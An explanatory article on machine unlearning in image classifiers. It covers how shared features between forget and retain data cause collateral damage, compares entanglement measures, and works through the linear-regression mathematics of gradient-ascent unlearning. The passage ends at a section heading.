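# Can a neural network forget some data without harming the rest? Shared features in machine unlearning

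## What unlearning asks of a network

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained machine learning model. The term dates from 2015, when the computer scientists Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang described systems able to forget data and whatever derives from them. Early work mostly served privacy law, particularly the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people ask companies to erase their personal data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) lists mislabelled records, dangerous knowledge and artistic styles among the things that researchers now try to remove. In every case, the model must also keep everything else it can do.

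Suppose a hospital has trained a network to sort photographs of the retina by disease, then withdraws one of its cameras and wants to remove what the network learned from that camera's pictures. *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (Nahass, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this case. The camera's training pictures form the forget set, and all the other training pictures form the retain set. The most direct remedy is to train a new network on the retain set alone. This retrained model never received a picture from the withdrawn camera, so it is the usual reference for successful removal. But retraining takes about as much computation as the first training did, and a hospital may no longer hold all the original data or have permission to reuse them. Unlearning methods therefore start from the network already in use and alter its weights,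 the numbers that training adjusts.

An image enters such a network as a grid of pixel values. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using its weights, and passes the results on. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to textures, parts and whole objects. The last layer before the classifier outputs a list of numbers, $h(x)$, which are the features of the image $x$. ResNet-50, the network that Nahass and colleagues used for medical images, has 2,048 of them. The classifier gives each possible label $k$ a score $w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. Every label's score uses the same features with different weights, so a change in an earlier layer that targets one group of images can shift the features of every other group.

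### Two goals under one name

Most formal work defines success as closeness to the retrained model. Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give slightly different networks. The definition has to compare two distributions of networks. Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the forget set, $A$ the training procedure and $U$ the unlearning procedure. In the version that Triantafillou and colleagues take over from earlier work, $U$ achieves $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible weights,

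$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, someone who inspects the weights can hardly tell which of the two procedures produced them. If both are zero, unlearning is exact.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) know of no exact unlearning method for neural networks that avoids retraining (*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*). The best available option is to divide the data among several networks and retrain only those that received a deleted example. Faster methods are approximate, and their $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are generally unknown, so researchers use indirect checks. They compare forget accuracy, the share of forget examples that the network still labels correctly, with that of the retrained model, or test whether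 an attacker can tell that the forget examples were once in the training data.

An unlearning method may be unable to come close to the reference, the retrained model. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) considers methods that receive only the trained weights and the forget set, and it measures closeness by a different quantity, the Rényi divergence. Two datasets can produce the same trained weights, yet deleting the same examples from each and retraining can produce very different models. The method receives identical inputs in both cases, so it cannot come close to both retrained models.

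Other researchers want the network to fail on the forget set. Nahass and colleagues require it to mislabel every forget image because they are concerned with maintenance, where no prediction should benefit from a camera's data after the camera is withdrawn. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, acknowledge that "forgetting" has both meanings and choose the lowest possible performance on the forget set, which they consider right for biased or offensive material. *ESC Erasing Space Concept for Knowledge Deletion* (2025) similarly objects that imitating the retrained model removes data but overlooks what users want in practice. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) combines both goals in one sentence, describing unlearning as either raising the loss (the measure of error that training lowers) on the forget data or approximating the retrained model.

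These goals can conflict. In an example from Triantafillou and colleagues, two circles and a star are removed from a dataset of shapes. The retrained model still recognises the removed circles because many others remain, but it gets the removed star wrong because few stars remain. A network that matches the retrained model must therefore label both circles correctly, while one that must fail on the forget set has to mislabel them, which is hard to arrange without risking errors on the other circles. The retinal photographs are a similar case. The retrained model still labelled 55% of test images from the withdrawn camera correctly, which Nahass and colleagues attribute to similar examples in the retain set.

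How much the two goals differ depends on memorisation. An example's memorisation score is the probability that a network predicts its given label after training on all the data, minus the probability after training on everything except that example. A picture of a cat mislabelled "chair" has a high score, because a network is unlikely to predict "chair" without having trained on that picture. An ordinary cat picture scores close to zero. If the forget set consists of ordinary cat pictures, the original network already behaves like the retrained one, so the first goal requires no change to the weights, while the second requires a drastic change.

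Training examples also affect how a network labels other examples. When the forget set strongly affects the labels of retained examples, the retrained model does worse on some of them. Under the first goal, some collateral damage (loss of performance on retained data through unlearning) is therefore correct, and a method is at fault only if it loses more performance than the retrained model does.

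Triantafillou and colleagues add another target, which is to remove a whole concept based on a few instances of it. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for this and call the removal of specific examples "untraining". The reference for unlearning would then be a network trained without any instances of the concept, even those outside the forget set.

### What a request can cover

A request may concern scattered examples, such as the photographs of fifty patients who withdrew consent. This is called instance-wise forgetting. The retain set still has many similar pictures with the same labels, so a model retrained without the deleted pictures treats them like any others outside its training data. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) therefore uses the criterion that performance on the forget set should approach the original network's performance on a held-out test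 set.

Class-wise forgetting removes every example of a label. A network retrained without those examples never learns to give the label, so its forget accuracy is zero and the two goals agree on accuracy. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) reports such removals on CIFAR-20, a collection of small photographs under 20 broad labels. For one class, retraining took accuracy from 82% to zero and left accuracy on the others at 82%. The agreement does not extend to the probabilities the model gives each label. A retrained model must still assign the forgotten images to other labels, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, approximates its behaviour by shifting probability towards the classes the images resemble. Methods that only lower the forgotten label's probability leave a different pattern among the remaining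 labels, which an attacker can use to identify the unlearned images.

In subclass forgetting, a network must forget only part of a class. *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (2026) gives the example of forgetting Persian cats in a network that learned only the label "cat". A network retrained without Persians would very probably still call a Persian a cat, but researchers usually want the network to mislabel Persians and still label other breeds correctly. Cheng and colleagues use the term "adjacent retain set" for the retained examples most closely tied to the forget set. CIFAR-100 divides the photographs in CIFAR-20 into 100 finer kinds. Cheng and colleagues remove one of these, aquarium fish, from a network that learns only the broad labels, so the adjacent retain set is the four other kinds labeled "fish". An average over all 99 remaining kinds can hide severe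 damage to those four. The hospital's request is also a case of subclass forgetting, since other cameras photographed the same diseases under the same labels.

### How the methods work

Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set alone and relies on the network gradually losing what training no longer reinforces. Gradient ascent changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. According to Zhao and colleagues, gradient ascent alone causes a large drop in performance on other data. Later versions also lower the loss on retained data at the same time.

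Relabelling trains the network to give forget examples wrong labels, either random ones or those of the nearest other class. SalUn, a widely used relabelling method, updates only the weights most salient to the forget set (*An Illusion of Unlearning?*, 2026). Zhao and colleagues suspect that if relabelling teaches the network to call one cat a lorry with high confidence, the network will also call a retained cat with nearly the same features a lorry.

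Teacher-student methods train a copy of the network, the student, against the outputs of another network, the teacher. In SCRUB, the teacher is the original network, and the student learns to match its outputs on retained data and diverge from them on the forget set. *RULER* (2026) describes a "bad teacher" variant in which the student learns to match the outputs of a network with random weights on forget examples.

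The remaining methods disturb hidden features or the weights that produce them. Some add noise to the features of forget examples. Selective Synaptic Dampening shrinks weights that are unusually important to the forget set. Other methods impair the weights and then repair the network with retained data.

### Related things and unrelated things in one unit

All these methods act on weights that retained images also use. Weights are often shared because related things have a real feature in common. Persians and tabbies both have fur, and retinal photographs from any camera show the edges of blood vessels. A network that already detects fur well gains little from learning a second detector for Persians only. *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (2026) reports that forgetting spilled over to visually similar classes, most strongly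 to the nearest, and attributes this to the shared representation. A little spread is sometimes welcome, since after a person's face is removed, worse performance on close look-alikes may prevent the model from reconstructing it. Other features are so general that no forget set corresponds to them. Triantafillou and colleagues cite edge detection, which may arise from many different training examples.

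A single neuron can also respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cites the famous example of a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, with overlapping representations. If such overlap is common, making a network forget cats could also impair its recognition of cars, and nobody would foresee this from the pictures.

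Superposition may not be common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a neuron with mixed responses does not by itself establish superposition, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such neurons also appear in models with spare capacity. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic examples. With architectural improvements to the Inception network, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. In small versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while large versions had separate neurons for particular cars. Limited capacity did not cause the small versions to combine cars and cats in one neuron.

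Evidence from language models points the same way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Cammarata, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 language models and found that larger models need more neurons for each piece of text. This result bears on how widely a computation is spread, but provides little evidence about whether neurons mix unrelated things.

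None of this work tested unlearning. But if Cammarata is right that networks mostly share features between similar inputs, the owner of a network can predict that unlearning will damage the adjacent retain set. Being able to predict the damage doesn't necessarily make it smaller.

### What clean separation would mean

The forget set and the retain set have no examples in common, but a more useful kind of separation requires that no retained example carry the same information as a forget example. A class unlike all the others comes close to meeting this requirement, while the withdrawn camera does not.

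Features are separable if the network can classify retained images without the features it uses for forget images. Setting the features characteristic of the forget set to zero in $h(x)$ would then leave every retained image's label unchanged. Entanglement is the degree to which the network uses the same features for forget and retain data, and researchers have devised several scores to measure it.

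For weights the condition is that some change to them alters the outputs for forget images and no others. Gradient ascent shows what this takes. A small step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $\eta\nabla L_f$, where $\nabla L_f$ is the direction in which the forget loss rises fastest. To a first approximation the loss on retained data changes by

$$\Delta L_r \approx \eta\,\nabla L_r\cdot\nabla L_f,$$

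which is zero only if the two gradients are perpendicular or one of them vanishes. If both losses depend in the same way on the weights of a common fur detector, those weights add a positive amount to the product and push the retained loss up.

Outputs separate when the network meets the chosen goal on the forget set and answers as before on the retain set. This condition is the easiest to check and the weakest. If two animals share fur but differ in face shape, changing only the classifier's weights can give them different labels while leaving the hidden layers unchanged.

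How much of this a hospital needs depends on its goal. If it only needs its network to behave like a retrained model, the network can keep its features for the vessel edges that all cameras capture, because the retrained model would use them too. If it wants the network to fail on the old camera's photographs, the features must include something that distinguishes those photographs from the rest, perhaps a colour cast, and the method must act on that without affecting the vessel features.

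## Measuring how far forget and retain features overlap

Before changing any weights, the hospital wants to know how much the old camera's photographs share features with the rest. Each image is a point in a space with one axis per feature (2,048 axes for ResNet-50), so the forget set and the retain set form two clouds of points. Measures of entanglement describe how the clouds relate with a single number, and different measures can give conflicting results even for clouds with simple shapes.

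### The Entanglement Score

Zhao and colleagues compare how widely the two clouds spread with how far apart they lie. Let $\mu_f$ and $\mu_r$ be the mean feature vectors of the forget set and the retain set, and $\mu$ the mean over all training images. The spread $V_f$ is the average squared distance of the forget points from $\mu_f$, and $V_r$ is the same quantity for the retain set. The Entanglement Score is

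$$ES=\frac{V_r+V_f}{\tfrac12\left(\|\mu_r-\mu\|^2+\|\mu_f-\mu\|^2\right)}.$$

A high score means wide clouds with nearly the same mean.

Suppose a network had only one feature, and the forget and retain sets were equally large, each with variance 1. If their means are +3 and −3, the overall mean is 0. The numerator is 1 + 1 = 2 and the denominator is ½(9 + 9) = 9, so the score is 2/9, or about 0.22, and the sets barely overlap. If the means are +0.3 and −0.3 instead, the denominator falls to 0.09, the score rises to about 22, and the sets overlap almost completely.

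The score also depends on the sizes of the sets, because $\mu$ lies closer to the mean of the larger one. If $\Delta$ is the distance between $\mu_f$ and $\mu_r$, the denominator is $0.25\Delta^2$ for equal sets. Zhao and colleagues removed 3,000 of 45,000 images, and for sets of those sizes the denominator is about $0.44\Delta^2$. With the same means and spreads, the score would therefore be 43% lower than for equal sets.

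Real networks score far above 22. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Zhao and colleagues built forget sets with scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. On CIFAR-100 the scores were 964, 2,831 and 3,877. A random forget set of the same size would score roughly 12,800, since chance separates the two means by about 2% of the clouds' spread. Forget sets chosen by memorisation scored between 14,737 and 58,683, so their means were at least about as close to the retain mean as a random set's would be. Heavily memorised pictures are unusual for their label, but as a group their features are not shifted in one direction.

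Two sets can have the same mean without overlapping. If the retain set is a tight cluster and the forget set is a ring around it, their means coincide, so the score's denominator is zero and the score has no upper bound. But the sets do not touch, and a threshold on distance from the centre separates them.

The ring matters in practice because Zhao and colleagues chose forget sets that were shells around the centre. They ranked all images by distance from the overall mean and took 3,000 from different parts of the ranking. If the images had been spread evenly in all directions, every shell would have had the same mean as the retain set and scored extremely high. The outermost shell scored lowest, so its images must have lain more to one side. The score therefore reflected how lopsided a shell was as well as its distance from the centre.

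Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, object that the score assumes well-shaped, convex clusters and relies heavily on their means. They also compute the score within each class and average the results. This helps when a forget set takes a few images from every class, because the overall forget and retain means then nearly coincide even if the features differ within classes. Their formula omits the factor ½ in the denominator, so their values are half those of Zhao and colleagues for the same features.

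### Distances between whole sets

The Fisher-type separability score turns the same comparison upside down. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, define it as

$$F=\frac{\|\mu_f-\mu_r\|^2}{V_f+V_r}.$$

For sets of equal size, $ES = 4/F$, so the two scores contain the same information, and the Fisher-type score is zero for the ring.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares individual points. It starts from a kernel, a function that rates the similarity of two points. The usual choice is $k(x,y)=\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which equals 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones. Then

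$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(f,f')}+\overline{k(r,r')}-2\,\overline{k(f,r)},$$

where each bar denotes an average over pairs: two forget points, two retain points, or one of each. If points resemble their own set more than the other set, the result is positive. MMD detects the ring, because the points in the centre are close to one another and far from the ring.

MMD depends heavily on the kernel width $\sigma$. With a very large $\sigma$, it measures little except the difference between the means. If $\sigma$ is very small, each point resembles only itself, and the result depends only on the number of points. Zhao and colleagues used MMD to check their Entanglement Score. On CIFAR-10, MMD fell from 0.052 to 0.028 as the score rose, as it should. On CIFAR-100, the score rose fourfold while MMD stayed at 0.0189, changing by less than 0.1%. The kernel was probably too narrow, because with 3,000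 forget and 42,000 retain images, such a kernel gives $\sqrt{1/3000+1/42000}\approx 0.0189$ whatever the features are. The CIFAR-100 check is therefore weak evidence for the score.

The Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to move one cloud onto the other. Imagine each forget point as a small heap of sand and each retain point as a hole to fill. A plan $\pi$ assigns sand to holes, and the distance is

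$$W_p=\Big(\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\,\|x-y\|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $p$ is usually 1 or 2. It takes the whole shape of each cloud into account and requires no kernel width.

The table shows these measures for the two one-feature examples and for a ring of radius 5 around a single point, with a kernel width of 1 and $p = 2$.

| Measure | Means at +3 and −3 | Means at +0.3 and −0.3 | Ring around a point |
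|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement Score | 0.22 | 22 | unbounded |
| Fisher-type score | 18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| MMD² | 1.15 | 0.07 | 1.08 |
| Wasserstein distance | 6 | 0.6 | 5 |

Tang and Khanna used a Wasserstein version of the score for this reason. They compared ordinary training with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The variance-based score did not clearly rank the two methods, but the Wasserstein version showed less entanglement with sharpness-aware training, both before and after unlearning.

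But the Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two clouds are, not whether they overlap. Two thin, parallel sheets of points can have a small distance between them even though a plane separates them perfectly. Doubling all of a network's features also doubles the distance but doesn't change the overlap. Finding the best plan takes a lot of computation for large sets, so researchers often use approximations. One fits a bell-shaped distribution to each cloud and compares only the means and covariances. Another, the sliced version, projects both clouds onto many random lines and averages the distances along them. If the clouds differ along only one of 2,048 directions, a random line captures on average 1/2,048 of the squared gap between their means.

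### Why many features mislead

Both variance-based scores add up the spread over all features, including those unrelated to the difference between the sets, so a high score can reflect the number of features rather than heavy overlap. The lowest CIFAR-10 score above, 310, is far higher than the 22 of the one-feature example, but it comes from ResNet-18, which has 512 features. If the spread were equal in every direction and in both sets, a score of 310 would put the means about 2.7 standard deviations apart along the line joining them.

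According to Yu and colleagues, the best plane for separating two such round clouds sorts a share $\Phi(\sqrt{\text{SNR}}/2)$ of the points correctly, where SNR is the squared distance between the means divided by the variance in one direction, and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. A score of 310 then corresponds to more than 90% correct, and a score of 1,612 to about 73%. Real features do not spread equally in all directions, so these figures are illustrative, but they show why scores from networks with different numbers of features are not comparable. Even with the same number of features, the score is only loosely related to accuracy. Yu and colleagues measured Fisher-type scores of 0.093 and 0.097 for two CIFAR-10 networks in which a linear probe identified the forgotten class with 83% and 70% accuracy, respectively.

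High dimension can also make two sets look separate when nothing distinguishes them. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the ways in which a plane through the origin can divide $N$ points in $d$ dimensions. The points must be in general position, meaning that no $d$ or fewer of them are linearly dependent. If a coin toss assigns each point to one of two groups, the probability that some plane separates the groups is

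$$P(N,d)=2^{1-N}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

This is the probability of getting at most $d-1$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. When $N \le d$, there are at most $d-1$ tosses, so separation is certain. When $N=2d$, the probability is exactly one half, by symmetry.

If the hospital split 3,000 images, each with 2,048 features, into two groups by tossing a coin, a plane would almost certainly separate the groups without error. The probability that no such plane exists equals the probability of getting more than 2,047 heads in 2,999 tosses, which is 20 standard deviations above the average. The probability that a separating plane exists is still 99.9% with 3,900 images, but drops to about 0.1% by 4,300. A classifier with a constant term effectively has one more feature, which barely changes these numbers.

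Perfect separation of the images used to fit the plane is therefore not evidence that the network treats forget data differently. A linear probe is informative only when tested on held-out data, so the hospital would have to fit the plane on some photographs and test it on others. If the two groups were divided at random, accuracy on the held-out photographs would stay near 50%, so accuracy well above that reflects a real difference. When Yu and colleagues applied unlearning to random samples, probe accuracy stayed near 50% for every method and for the retrained model.

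Distances between forget and retain features also need a baseline. In 2,048 dimensions, even a point's nearest neighbour may be far away, so the Wasserstein distance between two random halves of the same data is well above zero. Researchers can compare the forget-retain distance with the distance for a random split of the same size.

### Comparing directions instead of positions

A different family of measures asks which directions in feature space each set uses. *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* (2025), by Seo, Kim and Han, first finds the main directions of the retain features, the ones along which those features are largest. If the columns of the matrix $\hat U$ are these directions and the columns of $F_f$ are the features of the forget images, dimensional alignment is

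$$DA=\frac{\|F_fF_f^{\top}\hat U\hat U^{\top}\|_F}{\|F_fF_f^{\top}\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The product $\hat U\hat U^{\top}$ keeps only what lies along the retain directions. Alignment is 1 if the forget features lie entirely along them and 0 if they are perpendicular. Positions do not matter. In the one-feature examples there is only one direction, so alignment is 1 whether the means are at ±3 or at ±0.3.

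*UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) makes a similar comparison at every layer. Its method estimates which part of the weights the forget set produced and subtracts it. At each layer, it finds a few directions that characterise the forget set and measures how much of each lies within the directions of the retain set. With five kinds of tree from CIFAR-100 as the forget set, this overlap fell from 0.8–1.0 in the early blocks of a ResNet-50 to 0.4–0.6 in the last block. Editing the early layers, whose features serve all images, would therefore harm performance on the retain set more than editing the later ones.

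Unmerge removes less along a forget direction the more that direction overlaps with the retain directions. The exact solution of its objective removes a share $1/(1+\gamma+\lambda\sigma^2)$ of the weights along a forget direction, where $\sigma$ is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the closest retain direction, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are settings. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=50$, the share before an overall scaling is 67% for a direction that only the forget set uses ($\sigma=0$) and 2% for one that the retain set shares fully ($\sigma=1$).

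The measured overlap depends on how the directions are chosen. At the input to the classifier, the directions of greatest variation in the forget set gave an overlap of about 0.5, while directions fitted to distinguish forget from retain images gave 0.08 to 0.20 in the same networks. The fitted directions are better for editing, but they can miss much of what the forget images contain. Tang and colleagues therefore multiply the share of forget-set variation that the directions capture by one minus the overlap. This score was 0.17 for the trees and 0.07 for a random subset of images. For whole groups of classes in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it was only 0.07 to 0.10, although unlearning worked well there. A random subset of the same dataset is again the sensible baseline.

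A favourable score does not rule out damage to the adjacent retain set. Tang and colleagues also tried to forget a random half of the tree images and keep the other half. This request also scored 0.17, because trees as a group were still easy to distinguish. But the two halves came from the same classes, and no direction separated them. Unmerge lowered accuracy on the retained trees to between 67% and 73%, whereas a retrained model labelled at least 99.9% of them correctly. Average retain accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points because these trees made up only 2.6% of the retain set.

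*SCOPE* (2026) uses feature geometry alone to predict how much damage removing directions outright will do to retained data, and its predictions explained 93 to 100% of the variation in the measured damage. Deleting random subspaces with the same number of dimensions did far less damage, so the number of deleted directions was not the cause. Other papers measure entanglement outside the feature space. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) uses leverage matrices for a network's outputs, and *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) uses an overlap coefficient for concepts in image generators.

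### Why the desired value changes after unlearning

Unlearning is easier when the forget set's features are separate from the retain set's beforehand, because a method can change them with little effect on the others. Separation after unlearning may be a sign of failure, though, because a model retrained without the forget set never learned to group those images in a region of their own.

Seo and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a class instead of removing one. They trained a ResNet-18 on nine classes of CIFAR-10 and then gave it images of the tenth. The features of these images scattered among the nine known classes, mostly near the classes they resembled. After the researchers trained the network on all ten classes, the features of the tenth class moved away from the others and formed their own cluster. Unlearning the tenth class should scatter its features among the other nine again.

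Dimensional alignment was higher in the retrained network than in the original. For single classes, it rose from 0.34 to 0.79 on CIFAR-10, from 0.50 to 0.74 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.59 to 0.73 on Tiny ImageNet. For subclasses in CIFAR-20, it rose from 0.48 to 0.84.

Checks of a network's outputs can miss that its features have not changed. Seo and colleagues retrained only the final classifier on a small part of the retain set, leaving every feature as it was. Forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.9% to 0%, the same as for the retrained model, and an attack meant to detect former training images succeeded less often than it did on the retrained model. Both tests indicated that the network had forgotten the class, but its alignment was still 0.34 because its features were unchanged. Seo and colleagues then used alignment as a training target, and their method reached 0.79. The forgotten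 class was also about as hard to recover by clustering as in the retrained model. This is better evidence than the alignment score because the method was trained to improve alignment but not to make clustering harder.

Retrained models do not always scatter the forgotten class, however. In the chest X-ray experiment of Yu and colleagues, a retrained model still grouped images of the forgotten class in a visible cluster, though it had never trained on them. General features for lungs and disease can separate a class the model was never taught. The retrained models' Fisher-type scores also varied widely, from 0.031 on these X-rays to 0.453 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, one method brought the score down to 0.277, below the retrained value, but it mixed the classes by ruining the features, and its accuracy on retained classes was 2.4%. The target is therefore the retrained model's score, rather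 than complete mixing or complete separation.

Tang and colleagues adopt this target. They compute the distance $d$ between forget and retain features in the last layer before the classifier, and report the relative gap $|d_{\text{unlearned}}-d_{\text{retrained}}|/d_{\text{retrained}}$, averaged over two versions of MMD and two of the Wasserstein distance. A gap above 1 means that the sets lie too far apart, because a distance cannot fall more than 100% below the retrained model's. Tang and Khanna's 2025 paper had still marked lower entanglement after unlearning as better.

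Relabelling methods did badly on this test. In a ResNet-50 that had first trained on a large image collection, random relabelling cut accuracy on the forgotten trees from nearly 100% to 12%, and SalUn cut it to 4%. Their gaps were 1.21 and 1.01, against 0.22 for the network before unlearning. On Tiny ImageNet both methods had gaps of about 4. Both changed the labels the network gave to forgotten images, but they also pushed the features of those images further from those of the retain set. This is probably because a network must distinguish a retained image from a similar forgotten one to label the first correctly and the second wrongly. Some separation may therefore be unavoidable if the owner wants the network to fail on the forget set, but it is a defect if the owner wants the network to resemble a retrained model.

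The defect was largest when the forgotten images were scattered across classes. Tang and colleagues used each method to make a network forget 2,500 images drawn at random from all classes of CIFAR-100. The relabelling methods brought forget accuracy near or below the retrained level, but their feature gaps ranged from 16 to 82. After relabelling, an attacker could identify the forgotten images with 84 to 88% accuracy, compared with 63 to 68% for the retrained models. Unmerge kept the gap below 0.7, but only because it barely changed the network, and it did not reproduce retraining either.

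Unmerge came closer on whole classes. For the trees, its better variants had a gap of about 0.10 in networks trained from scratch, compared with 0.67 before unlearning. In the pretrained network, Unmerge's gaps were 0.25 to 0.32, slightly worse than the 0.22 before unlearning, when the features were already near the retrained distance. A method can also have a small gap and still unlearn poorly. On Tiny ImageNet, a projection method that Kodge and colleagues published in 2024 had a gap of only 0.04, but the network still labelled 18% of the forget set correctly and lost 7 points of test accuracy.

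## What mathematics says about shared features

The measures above describe overlap but do not predict how much damage a particular overlap will cause. *Loss is Not Behavior* derives an exact formula for that damage in linear regression, where each output is a weighted sum of fixed inputs. The formula covers GradDiff, a common form of gradient ascent that raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on retained data. It also holds for the last layer of a network if the hidden layers stay fixed and the loss is squared error, because the features $h(x)$ are then the fixed inputs.

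### The gap from retraining

Let the rows of $X_r$ and $X_f$ be the retained and forget inputs, $y_r$ and $y_f$ their targets, $n$ the total number of examples and $\theta$ the weights. The two losses are

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{2n}\|X_r\theta-y_r\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2,\qquad F(\theta)=\frac{1}{2n}\|X_f\theta-y_f\|^2,$$

where the term with $\lambda$, the regularisation, penalises large weights. GradDiff minimises $R-\rho F$, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the ascent. The original training minimised $R+F$, which is the case $\rho=-1$, and retraining minimises $R$ alone, which is $\rho=0$. Removal only requires going from −1 to 0, so any positive $\rho$ overshoots the retrained model.

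The size of the overshoot depends on the retain Hessian,

$$H_r=\frac1n X_r^{\top}X_r+\lambda I,$$

which describes how steeply the retain loss rises as the weights move away from its minimum. It is large in directions that the retained inputs use. In directions they never use it equals $\lambda$, so only the regularisation resists a change there. Two further matrices follow from it:

$$K_{ff}=X_fH_r^{-1}X_f^{\top},\qquad K_{rf}=X_rH_r^{-1}X_f^{\top}.$$

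Forget self-leverage, $K_{ff}$, measures how far a push on the forget examples moves their own outputs. It is large for examples unlike the retained ones. Retain cross-leverage, $K_{rf}$, measures how far the same push moves the retained outputs. For any other set of inputs $X_a$, such as test images, $K_{af}=X_aH_r^{-1}X_f^{\top}$ measures how far the push moves their outputs.

Let $\theta_r$ be the retrained weights and $e_f=X_f\theta_r-y_f$ the retrained model's error on the forget set. Write the weights that GradDiff reaches as $\theta_r+\Delta$. The gradient of $R-\rho F$ is zero there, which gives

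$$H_r\Delta=\frac{\rho}{n}X_f^{\top}\tilde e,\qquad \tilde e=X_f\Delta+e_f,$$

where $\tilde e$ is the unlearned model's error on the forget set. Multiplying both sides by $X_fH_r^{-1}$ gives $\tilde e-e_f=\frac{\rho}{n}K_{ff}\tilde e$, and hence $\tilde e=(I-\frac{\rho}{n}K_{ff})^{-1}e_f$. Multiplying by $X_aH_r^{-1}$ instead gives the gap between the two models' outputs:

$$X_a\Delta=\frac{\rho}{n}K_{af}\Big(I-\frac{\rho}{n}K_{ff}\Big)^{-1}e_f.$$

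The inverse amplifies the error because the gradient of squared error grows with the error, so each ascent step makes the next one larger. $K_{af}$ then carries the amplified error to the other outputs. If $\rho/n$ times the largest eigenvalue of $K_{ff}$ reaches 1, the ascent outweighs the retain loss and the formula no longer applies.

In linear regression, a Newton step from the original weights $\theta_o$ to $\theta_o-H_r^{-1}\nabla R(\theta_o)$ leaves no gap. $R$ is exactly quadratic, so its curvature is the same everywhere and the step lands on its minimum, $\theta_r$, however much the two sets overlap. Shared features therefore do not prevent exact removal here. Raising the forget loss leaves a gap because it is a different objective from retraining. The Newton step requires $H_r$, which has a row and a column for every weight. Even for a network of 19,090 weights, the size used in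 the paper's tests, $H_r$ has about 364 million entries.

Retraining also changes the outputs on the retained data, by $\frac1n K_{rf}$ times the original model's error on the forget set. Cross-leverage therefore governs both the change that removal requires and the unwanted change that ascent adds.

### One retained and one forgotten input

A simple example has one retained input and one forget input, both of length 1, with $n=2$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\rho=0.1$. The Hessian is 0.6 along the retained input and 0.1 perpendicular to it. If the angle between the inputs is $\varphi$, then $K_{ff}=\cos^2\varphi/0.6+\sin^2\varphi/0.1$ and $K_{rf}=\cos\varphi/0.6$.

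| Angle | $K_{ff}$ | $K_{rf}$ | Forget output shift, per unit of $e_f$ | Retain output shift, per unit of $e_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 60° | 7.92 | 0.83 | 0.655 | 0.069 |
| 90° | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

When the angle between the forget and retained inputs is 0°, the inputs are identical, so their outputs must change together, and the retained example keeps both nearly unchanged. At 60°, the forget output changes over nine times as much as the retained one. At 90°, the inputs share no features, so only the forget output changes.

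The error $e_f$ also depends on the angle. Suppose both targets are 1. The retrained model gives the retained input an output of 0.83 and the forget input $0.83\cos\varphi$, so $e_f$ is −0.17 at 0°, −0.58 at 60° and −1 at 90°. The retained output then falls by 0.015 at 0°, by 0.040 at 60° and not at all at 90°. The damage is greatest close to 60°. Forgetting a near-copy does little damage because the retrained model already predicts it well, so there is little error to amplify.

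When the retained input has target 1 and the forget input has target −1, ascent pushes the retained output towards its own target. At 0°, that output rises from 0.83 to 1.0. In this small example, the retained inputs at risk are those that partly resemble the forget input and have the same target. The adjacent retain set in subclass forgetting is in this position. For image generators, a separate theorem puts a lower bound on the damage to neighbouring concepts.

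Full separation protects the retained input but does not make the unlearned model resemble the retrained one. At 90°, with both targets equal to 1, the original model's output on the forget input is 0.83 and the retrained model's is 0. GradDiff lowers this output to −1, which is further from the retrained model's output than 0.83 was, so the result suits only an owner who wants the model to fail on the forget input.

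### From regression to networks

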